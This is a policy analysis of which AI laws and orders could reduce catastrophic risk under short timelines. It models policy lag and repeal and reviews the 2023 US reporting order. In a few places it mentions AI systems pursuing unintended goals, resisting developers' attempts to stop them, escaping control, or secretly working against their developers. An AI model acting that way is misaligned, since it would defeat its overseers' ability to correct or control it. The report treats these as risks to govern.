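# Which AI policies can reduce catastrophic risk within a few years

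## Short timelines and the steps between a proposal and its effect

AI policy consists of the laws, executive orders, agreements and company commitments that shape how firms build, test and release artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or damage on a national or global scale. Someone might use a very capable system to cripple a power grid or make a biological weapon, or a system might pursue goals its developers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

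A lever is a measure or legal power that a government can use to change what AI companies do. Levers take time to work, because somebody has to draft the text, win the votes, hire the staff and wait for the first filings. A two-year delay hardly matters if the danger is twenty years away, but it makes the policy too late if the danger is one year away. The value of a proposal therefore depends partly on when the danger will arrive, and forecasts of that differ by decades.

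### What forecasters expect

A short timeline is a forecast that AI systems able to cause a catastrophe will arrive within about five years. Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think such systems are as likely as not to have arrived, so someone with a median of 2028 still sees a 50% chance that they arrive later.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose researchers wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the best-known short timelines. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that the length of software task an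 AI agent can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed.

In August the AI Futures Project added a method that uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made company engineers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. Extrapolations from task length and from company revenue gave similar dates. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

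The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters gives very different forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the institute, reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, is 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding because it requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

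Some of the gap between 2028 and 2050 exists because the two dates are for different things. An automated coder does one job inside an AI company, while the institute's AGI does nearly every desk job in the economy. But a fairer comparison, which became possible in November, still shows a disagreement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 after eleven weeks inside the company, estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their forecasts much earlier. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately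 slows progress. They define this as a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given that milestone only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That milestone is close to the institute's AGI, which the median expert gives a 25% chance of arriving by 2039.

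METR's report is the best outside evidence on the November numbers, but readers cannot check most of it, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement, and that growth before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. Lifland and colleagues wrote in a hurry and acknowledge that their modeling may contain errors. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. A surprise of that size is a reason both to revise one's dates and to trust the model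 less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Company leaders have also shortened their forecasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in two to three years, down from three to five, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Both men have a company to promote, and Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to get governments to take the technology seriously.

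Even so, recent track records favor the faster forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The institute's own survey supports this. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. The panel also answered half a year before METR's report, so its forecast of 2050 does not reflect the newest evidence.

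Eighteen months is a short record, though, and the forecast dates keep shifting. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, as *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026) shows. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found none especially reliable. A sensible policy would probably allow for a range of dates. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

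### The date that matters for policy

A policy to prevent a catastrophe has to be working by the time an AI system can first cause one, and no forecast of AGI gives that date. The institute's definition of AGI requires competence in every mainly non-physical occupation, but a system that could find and exploit flaws in hospital software would be dangerous even if it were bad at tax law. A hostile government would also pay far more than five times a human wage for it. In 2026, the institute's median expert placed AGI in 2050, but AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents that same year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

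Different dangers may also arrive at different times. For loss of human control over AI, the milestone to watch is probably recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. If she is right, a law that took effect only when AGI arrived would start after a developer had crossed its own safety threshold.

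Public release is a poor trigger for similar reasons. The Indian Express notes that the acceleration METR measured depends partly on three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased. Even before a model's release, thieves can steal it or its developer can lose control of it.

Dangerous capability is a vague standard for judging policy. Whether a system can cause a catastrophe depends on who has access to it and how good the defenses are, so two careful people can disagree about whether AI has already reached that point. But even a forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 can have good reason to want a law in force next year. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and its experts on average gave a 35% chance to an effect at least as great as that of agriculture.

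### From proposal to changed decision

Every policy goes through the same steps. Someone proposes it, a body with the necessary power adopts it, and it comes into force, often months later. Developers comply, which can mean hiring people, running tests and filing reports. Officials enforce it by checking the filings and penalizing firms that break the rules. Finally, a developer or an official makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as postponing a release or warning the operators of a vulnerable network. The earlier steps reduce risk only by leading to such decisions.

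The steps between a proposal and its effect can happen in a different order. Companies that expect a law sometimes comply before it takes effect, and a credible threat of penalties may work even if no one is fined. A policy's lag is the time from the start of serious work on it until it changes what developers must do or what officials know. Any resulting change in their decisions can come even later.

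Many proposals never get past the first step. Semafor reported that in September 2026 a bipartisan Senate bill was privately gathering support, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna was circulating a five-step plan. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), Hashim expected another federal bill, GAAIA, to stall because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections and the Republican leadership was reportedly skeptical.

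A law can pass quickly and still affect developers too late. Suppose a state legislator introduces a bill in January 2027 that requires developers to report dangerous-capability tests on their models, including models still in training. The governor signs it in April, which is very quick. The law gives companies until January 1, 2028 to prepare. The first reports cover January through June 2028 and are due in July. The agency's two analysts finish reading them in October, and an official then presses one developer to tighten security around a model. If that model became dangerous in December 2027, the official is acting ten months late, 21 months after the bill was introduced.

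Now suppose the legislature doesn't pass the law until October 2027, but the duty applies from the day of signature and the first reports are due within thirty days. The official reads them in November, a month before the model becomes dangerous. This version takes three times as long to pass but leads to a decision eleven months sooner. A lever's coverage, the probability that it is in force when the danger arrives, depends on start dates and filing deadlines as well as on the vote.

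### Who can create and undo each legal form

A policy's legal form determines who must agree to start or end it. The table shows these requirements for the United States.

| Form | Who can create it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone, using powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives | The same president or a successor, with a new order; Congress; the courts |
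| Agency rule | An agency with authority from Congress, usually after it publishes a draft and takes public comments | The agency, through a new rule; Congress; the courts |
| Statute | A legislature, with the signature of the president or governor or enough votes to override a veto | A later legislature; the courts; for a state law, also Congress, through pre-emption (the displacement of state law by federal law) |
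| Voluntary agreement | Companies, among themselves or with a government | Any signatory, by leaving or by ignoring it |
| International agreement | Two or more governments; a formal US treaty also needs two-thirds of the senators present | Any party that withdraws |

If one person can create a policy, one person can generally undo it, so the quickest forms tend to be the least secure. Executive orders also mostly direct federal agencies, and they can impose duties on a private company only where the president already has the legal power to do so. The closest EU equivalent of a federal statute is a regulation, which the European Commission proposes and the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments adopt.

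Different forms of policy often come in sequence. A statute may tell an agency to write the detailed rules, which must then be proposed, adopted and reach their own start date before any developer has to act.

### How policy could lower the risk

A policy can lower catastrophic risk in five main ways: information, restraint, security, response and coordination. Information means that officials and the public learn what companies already know, which helps only if someone acts on it. After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders and policy makers find it hard to judge how fast progress inside the labs is (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) asks frontier companies to publish what they know about the automation of their own research, arguing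 that outside experts could then model the trend and governments could respond better.

Restraint slows or stops the development of dangerous systems. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing more openness from the labs and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group's forecast dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so successful restraint would delay the danger and give every other policy more time to work.

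Security for dangerous models mainly means preventing theft of their weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may get the weights too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends security guidelines for weights, with a prototype in a government facility.

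Once something has gone wrong, officials need the authority, contacts and technical staff to shut down a rogue agent or warn its next targets. Having these in place beforehand does little to prevent the first failure, but can keep it from growing into a catastrophe.

Coordination addresses the fear that whoever slows down alone will lose ground to a rival. IFP suggests that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. Each government has to take such an agreement through its own process, so it takes effect only when the slower one finishes.

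## How to estimate the value of a policy that may arrive too late

Suppose a foundation can pay for one more year of work on an AI bill. What that year achieves depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much of the risk the law would remove, how far the extra work raises its chance of passing, and whether the law will be in force when the danger arrives. Multiplying these four quantities gives the marginal effect, the difference that one more unit of work makes:

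effect of extra work = baseline risk × share of risk removed × change in probability of adoption × coverage

This formula is the report's own illustration, and the numbers below are assumptions, not estimates. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, the law would remove 5% of that risk, a year of work raises the chance of passage by two percentage points, and coverage is 0.26. The work then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.26, or about 1 in 38,000. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the work saves 260 lives in expectation.

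### Deriving coverage

If the danger arrives at a constant rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years. The lag L is measured in years. If a policy is repealed at a constant rate of h per year, it lasts 1/h years on average, so a rate of 0.05 means an average life of 20 years.

For the lever to be in force at the right moment, the danger must first hold off until the lag is over. The probability of that is exp(−λL), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. After that, the danger must arrive before anyone repeals the lever. On any given day the chances of danger and of repeal are in the proportion λ to h, so the probability that the danger comes first is λ/(λ + h). Multiplying the two probabilities gives:

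coverage = exp(−λL) × λ/(λ + h)

A policy that a government repeals before any danger appears protects nobody, so a policy can succeed only if the danger arrives before repeal. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* also allows for reductions in risk that wear off. It extends an earlier model of efforts to prevent human extinction so that their effects can last for different lengths of time.

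The next example compares an executive order with a statute. The order takes three months (L = 0.25) and has a repeal rate of 0.8, so it lasts 15 months on average. The statute takes two and a half years (L = 2.5) and has a repeal rate of 0.05.

| Coverage | Danger arrives in 2 years on average | Danger arrives in 10 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Order alone | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Statute alone | 0.26 | 0.52 |
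| Both, if they survive independently | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The order and the statute have equal coverage when the mean arrival time is about 2.4 years. With a constant rate, the median is 69% of the mean, or about 20 months here, which is mid-2028 for a forecast made in November 2026. The comparison assumes that both policies would remove the same share of risk. If the statute removed a third more than the order, it would be better even with a mean of two years, and statutes can often impose duties that orders cannot. The two together do well in both columns because the order mostly covers the period before the statute starts.

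The formula also shows what to improve in a law that is certain to pass. Bringing it forward by six months raises its coverage by 28% if the mean arrival time is two years, but by only 5% if it is ten. Removing all risk of repeal raises coverage by 10% with the two-year mean and by 50% with the ten-year mean. So people who expect danger soon should mostly push for an earlier start date, and people who expect it later should mostly protect the law from repeal.

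### Testing the assumptions

A constant rate makes danger more likely to arrive this month than in any single later month, which few forecasters believe. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaked in 2028, had a median of 2030 and left a 10% chance for dates more than 25 years away. Ord divided it by presidential term, with 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. On that forecast, an order that the next president revoked on taking office could have covered at most 28% of the danger, even if the current president signed it immediately. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, which makes such an order look better.

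The spread of possible dates matters even when the average stays the same. If danger were certain to arrive in two years, the statute's coverage would be zero and the order's 0.25. At three years, the statute's coverage would be 0.98 and the order's 0.11. The statute's coverage of 0.26 in the two-year column comes entirely from the 29% chance that the danger takes longer than two and a half years.

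Published forecasts can have longer tails than a constant rate allows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, cites AI Futures Project forecasts of how long one stretch of capability growth will take. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months and their 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Constant rates with the same medians would give 90th percentiles of 2.5 to 5 years. A longer tail makes it more likely that slow, durable policies will take effect in time to help.

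More seriously, the formula treats danger as a single moment, but AI systems able to cause a catastrophe could be around for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates state hazard, which builds up as long as the world is exposed, from step hazard, which comes with each advance in capability. A widely available model that can help design a pathogen would mainly be a state hazard, since someone could misuse it on any day. Training a more capable successor that might escape control would be a step hazard.

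*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives each kind half of the total in its baseline case and assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range it studies. On the exponential curve it uses, an advance at the top of that range is nine times as dangerous as an equal advance at the bottom. Under these assumptions, the danger grows after it first appears.

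Suppose, then, that the danger begins at a random date as before and lasts for D years, with the risk spread evenly over them. Coverage becomes the average chance that the lever is in force on each day of that period. For a period longer than the lag, it works out as:

average coverage = λ/(λ + h) × [(1 − exp(−λL))/λ + (1 − exp(−h(D − L)))/h] / D

If the mean arrival time is two years and the danger lasts five years, the statute's average coverage is 0.69 and the order's is 0.11. A statute that misses the beginning of the danger is still in force for most of what follows, whereas the order has usually been revoked by then. The statute's average coverage is higher than the order's if the danger lasts more than about ten months. Durability therefore matters even on short timelines, unless most of the risk falls in the first few months. That could happen if a system escaped control soon after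 training, and a law that took effect a year later would do little about it.

The assumption that the order and the statute survive independently matters little. The order has only a 17% chance of lasting until the statute starts, so the two rarely overlap, and their combined coverage stays close to 0.6 however their repeals are connected. Coverage changes more if the order delays the statute. If legislators relax once the president has acted and the statute comes a year later, combined coverage with the two-year mean falls from 0.58 to 0.49, which is still better than either policy alone.

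The chance of repeal can also depend on the danger. Visible danger may make a law harder to repeal, which would raise its coverage. But a race between companies or countries could both bring the danger closer and increase the pressure to remove rules that slow the race. A constant repeal rate also ignores elections, although an executive order is much more likely to be revoked in the month a new president takes office than in the month before.

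Finally, a crisis can speed up lawmaking. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. If a frightening but survivable AI incident cut the statute's lag from two and a half years to one, its coverage would rise from 0.26 to 0.55, assuming a mean arrival time of two years. A 27% chance of such an incident would be enough to raise the statute's expected coverage to the order's. But the incident might also suggest that the danger is closer than people thought. If it halved the estimated mean arrival time to one year, the faster statute's coverage would be only 0.35.

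### Concentrating on early danger or hedging

The model doesn't specify how much weight to give scenarios in which danger comes early. Early writing on the timing of safety work mostly recommended patience. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) appeared when a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. Ord argued that when a threat is distant, people can't tell which risk will matter most or which approach will work, so specific research done decades ahead could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But he thought work that improves the field's direction, builds skills or recruits more people could be worth ten times as much if done early.

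Ord made an exception for work with what he called serial depth, in which each stage has to finish before the next can begin. Research with many such stages may have to start early, because adding people at the end cannot make up for lost time. He was less certain of this consideration than of the others, but it fits legislation well, since extra lawyers cannot review a company's first safety report before the law requires the company to write one.

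Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for working on scenarios in which AI arrives early, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and each of them will make more difference. He assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, so one more researcher adds ten times as much in a field of ten as in a field of a hundred. He then asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. Their median answers made the early scenario 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but they judged present work 1.5 times as relevant to it and expected it to receive a tenth as much total effort. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives an advantage of about 3 to 1 for work on the early scenario.

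He also tried the opposite assumption, that effort now attracts proportionally more effort later, and got about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the late scenario. Both results rest on guesses from five to eight people, and his "early" period ran until 2035. His reasoning still applies to a choice between 2027 and 2035, though his numbers don't. It also applies directly to policy, because a bill that must pass by next summer can rely only on people who already know how to write it.

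Ten years later, concern had moved to the next two or three years. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argued that the world needs a detailed plan if there is even a 10% chance that AI will be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He imagined a company willing to carry out any plan that delayed it by no more than three months. At a minimum, he wanted the company to secure its model weights and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not secretly working against its developers.

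Hobbhahn assumed no major treaties and no large new laws in the United States or Britain, though he allowed for some mandatory commitments and outside audits. In the model's terms, he set the coverage of ambitious legislation to zero. This assumption is sensible for a company, which cannot count on a government to act, but it gives a funder no reason to neglect policy. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, described in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), instead depends on a joint regulatory regime between the United States and China. Plan A could restrain far more than a single company's plan could, but only if the two governments agree in time.

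In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warned against planning only for early arrival dates. His median for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He put the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to have an effect, such as a book, keeps about 80% of its value. The exp(−λL) factor in the coverage formula represents this remaining share. With a mean arrival time of two years, the same project would keep only 8%.

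Ord told Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He wants governments to do more to prepare for that possibility, while also working on institutions and treaties that take many years to build. But he suspects that AI safety specialists may already be betting too heavily on AI arriving early.

In his reply to Ord, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted that the uncertainty is wide but concluded that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks scenarios where AI comes early are more neglected, more dangerous and easier to plan for, because less will have changed. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes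 early.

Greenblatt's probabilities alone would not favor quick policies. They correspond to a constant rate with a mean wait of roughly seven to nine years, at which the statute's coverage is 0.52 and the order's is at most 0.14. His case for concentrating therefore depends on leverage (how much good a given effort does in one world compared with another) and on whether the danger arrives with automated research or some years later.

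Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, disputes the claim that work has more leverage if timelines are short. They compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time lets the field grow and learn, but it also lets governments and other funders join, which leaves less for each newcomer to do. They also argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that survives is a good one. Taylor rated the expected future 29% better if the date is 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill rated it 54% better. Work in the 2027 scenario would therefore have to remove that much more risk to be equally valuable.

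MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet that threshold. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before 2028. MacAskill and Taylor say that making the estimates on a different day could have reversed the order, and much of the result depends on guesses about Chinese influence and concentrated power. For someone who only wants to prevent mass death, the quality of the surviving world doesn't matter, so the case for early worlds is stronger.

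In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney leans slightly toward planning for early AI. He suggests using the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. One of his reasons is that people can change course if they prepare for early AI and it comes late, but they have no time to recover from the opposite mistake. But he notes that some policy work may have better prospects later, because the Trump administration may be unusually unreceptive to safety regulation. He expects US government policy work to matter on nearly all timelines, and work on Chinese or middle-power policy to matter more on longer ones.

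A single planning date is too crude for choosing between policies. Delaney partly concedes this when he says that in theory people should weight every timeline by its likelihood. If the mean arrival time is two years, the 30th percentile is less than nine months away. A planner who used that as the deadline would drop the statute, even though adding it to the order nearly doubles total coverage.

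Someone who gives equal odds to a mean of two years and a mean of ten gets an average coverage of 0.22 for the order and 0.39 for the statute. They would prefer the order only if they thought protection was worth more than about five times as much in the two-year world as in the ten-year world, or if they put more than 84% on the two-year world. A difference that large is possible if early danger is neglected enough, but MacAskill and Taylor's argument gives reason to doubt it. The comparison also changes once one of the policies is secured. If the order is already in place, securing the statute adds 0.24 to coverage in the two-year world and 0.51 in the ten-year world. If the statute is already certain, the order adds 0.32 in the two-year world and 0.09 in the ten-year world.

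## The 2023 US order that required developers to report

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 required developers to report to the government on their models, tests and security. This requirement took effect within three months and ended the day Donald Trump returned to office. The order in the coverage example above had a similarly short delay and duration.

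### The legal power and the duty

For legal authority, Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense. He relied on section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A 2012 order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly surveys industries. The Act is best known for Title I, which lets the government have its orders filled before a company's other orders or make the company accept a contract.

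The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The order defined such a model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. Companies had to report:

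- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws, and what they had done in response.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computation the training will use, but not whether the model will be able to help design a weapon. The order therefore covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

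The order avoided two likely delays. The Commerce Department was supposed to set technical thresholds, but the order included thresholds that applied until it did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing, and in the meantime companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

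Commerce received the reports, and the Defense Production Act made them confidential unless the president found that secrecy was contrary to the national defense. Section 4.2 gave nobody the power to stop a training run or delay a release, so an official alarmed by a report would have had to persuade the company to act or use another law. Commerce later said the reports would inform decisions such as which models were secure enough for defense suppliers, whether the government should invest in safer models, and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

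### From signature to revocation

| Date | Event | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the order | 0 |
| January 26, 2024 | Commerce issues a mandatory survey to developers | 88 |
| January 28, 2024 | The 90-day deadline | 90 |
| September 11, 2024 | Commerce publishes a proposed rule for quarterly reports | 317 |
| October 11, 2024 | Public comments close | 347 |
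| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the order | 448 |

Commerce's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) gives the survey date, and a note to the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, records the revocation. The 90-day deadline was for Commerce to impose the reporting duty, not for companies to answer. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, described the companies as starting to report on January 29, when the survey was three days old. Officials probably learned little from the survey until some weeks later.

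The reporting duty began 88 days after Biden signed the order and lasted 360 days. Work on the policy had started earlier, since the order built on voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House in July 2023, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). Counted from those commitments, the lag was about six months. That is still very fast for a binding duty on private companies, and Commerce probably managed it because it already had the legal power and an office that ran mandatory surveys.

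If the danger arrived at a constant rate, with an average wait of two years after the signature, it would have had a 34% chance of arriving during those 360 days. With an average wait of ten years, the chance would have been 9%.

Even these figures make the order look better than it was, because they rest on the assumption that officials had up-to-date information for the whole period. The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", but Commerce is known to have issued only one survey. Its proposed rule would have required companies to report anything that had changed since they answered, which suggests that they had no regular duty to do so yet. A company that changed its training plans in the summer of 2024 may not have had to tell anyone unless Commerce asked again.

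### Compliance and results

Some companies answered the survey. Commerce referred to them in its proposed rule but didn't name them or say how many there were. No public record shows that anyone refused or paid a penalty.

The reports are not publicly known to have changed any decision. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) presented the reporting requirement itself as the achievement, and Commerce never published even a summary of the answers. Confidentiality partly explains the lack of public information, so the reports may have prompted a private warning or a change in a company's security. But this case gives funders no evidence that the reporting order reduced risk.

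The threshold may also have been too high to produce many reports. In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". The order took effect before most of the models it was meant to cover existed. Starting early would have suited a lasting requirement, but Trump revoked the order just as more models were likely to cross the threshold.

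### Objections to the order

Critics objected most strongly to using a defense production law for AI safety. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, criticized Biden for basing testing and reporting requirements on a Cold War-era statute. Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Republicans called the reporting duty "overreach".

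One reply was that presidents use the Act routinely. Roll Call noted that Trump himself had used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to restrict medical exports and increase production of essential supplies. This shows that the Act can be used outside wartime, but producing more medical supplies is much closer to its original purpose than requiring developers to report whether a chatbot can help with a pathogen.

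Commerce had a better answer in the text of section 705, which covers studies of the industrial base. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already relied on AI, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. It justified questions about biological weapons by saying that defense industries must prepare for enemies who use the same models. The argument is strongest for security and reliability, because a defective model could harm the military directly, and weaker for misuse by terrorists, which is less directly linked to industrial capacity. The order ended before any court ruled on the question.

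The burden on companies looks modest. Commerce estimated a total of 5,000 hours of work a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, and Commerce described every company affected as a well-resourced technology firm. Keeping the reports secret was arguably a greater concern. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive", and almost a year after the order it was still asking the public how to collect and store it.

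*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also objected to thresholds based on computation. Computation measures what goes into a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss them.

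The order partly allowed for this. It set the biological threshold a thousand times lower and told Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly. Unlike capability tests, a computation threshold also lets officials ask about a model before training begins. But updating a threshold takes staff and political support, and the order lost both before Commerce had finalized any revision.

### The unfinished rule

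The proposed rule would have made the one-off survey a quarterly requirement. Companies would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days, with 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven to clarify them. Commerce left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

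Officials have not publicly explained why they didn't finish the rule, but lack of time explains most of it. Commerce published the proposal seven and a half months after the survey. When comments closed, the administration had 101 days left to read them, revise the text and take it through White House review, which was required because the rule was classed as significant. A copy that the policy database AGORA collected on November 15, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was still a draft. By then Trump had won the election, so officials would have been finishing a rule for a president whose party opposed it.

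The order also set a deadline for a first demand for information but none for a final rule. Agencies counted the 90-day task as complete once the survey was out, so the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) could announce in October 2024 that they had finished every action due in the first year on schedule. If the final rule had also had a deadline, its absence would have counted as a failure.

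Finishing the rule in December 2024 would have had little immediate benefit. The next quarterly notices were due on January 15, 2025, five days before the inauguration, and companies would have had until after the inauguration to answer follow-up questions. But a final rule would have been harder to remove than the order, because Commerce would normally have had to repeal it through a new rulemaking. The new Congress could have canceled it faster, since federal law lets Congress strike down recently completed rules with simple majorities and the president's signature. To survive, the rule probably had to be final by the summer of 2024, and Commerce had not even proposed it by then.

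### Federal reporting since January 2025

The next mandatory reporting duty in the United States began 346 days after the revocation, when California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. As of mid-November 2026, the federal government had gone almost 22 months without replacing the original duty, nearly twice as long as that duty had lasted.

Neither the Trump administration nor Congress is known to have revived the DPA for AI reporting. But *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that in February 2026, Pentagon officials who wanted fewer restrictions on military AI told Anthropic they might invoke the DPA to use the company's models without its consent. Rozenshtein thought the threat probably relied on Title I and considered it far more coercive than Biden's reporting duty. He also noted that Biden's order made it harder for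 Anthropic to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all.

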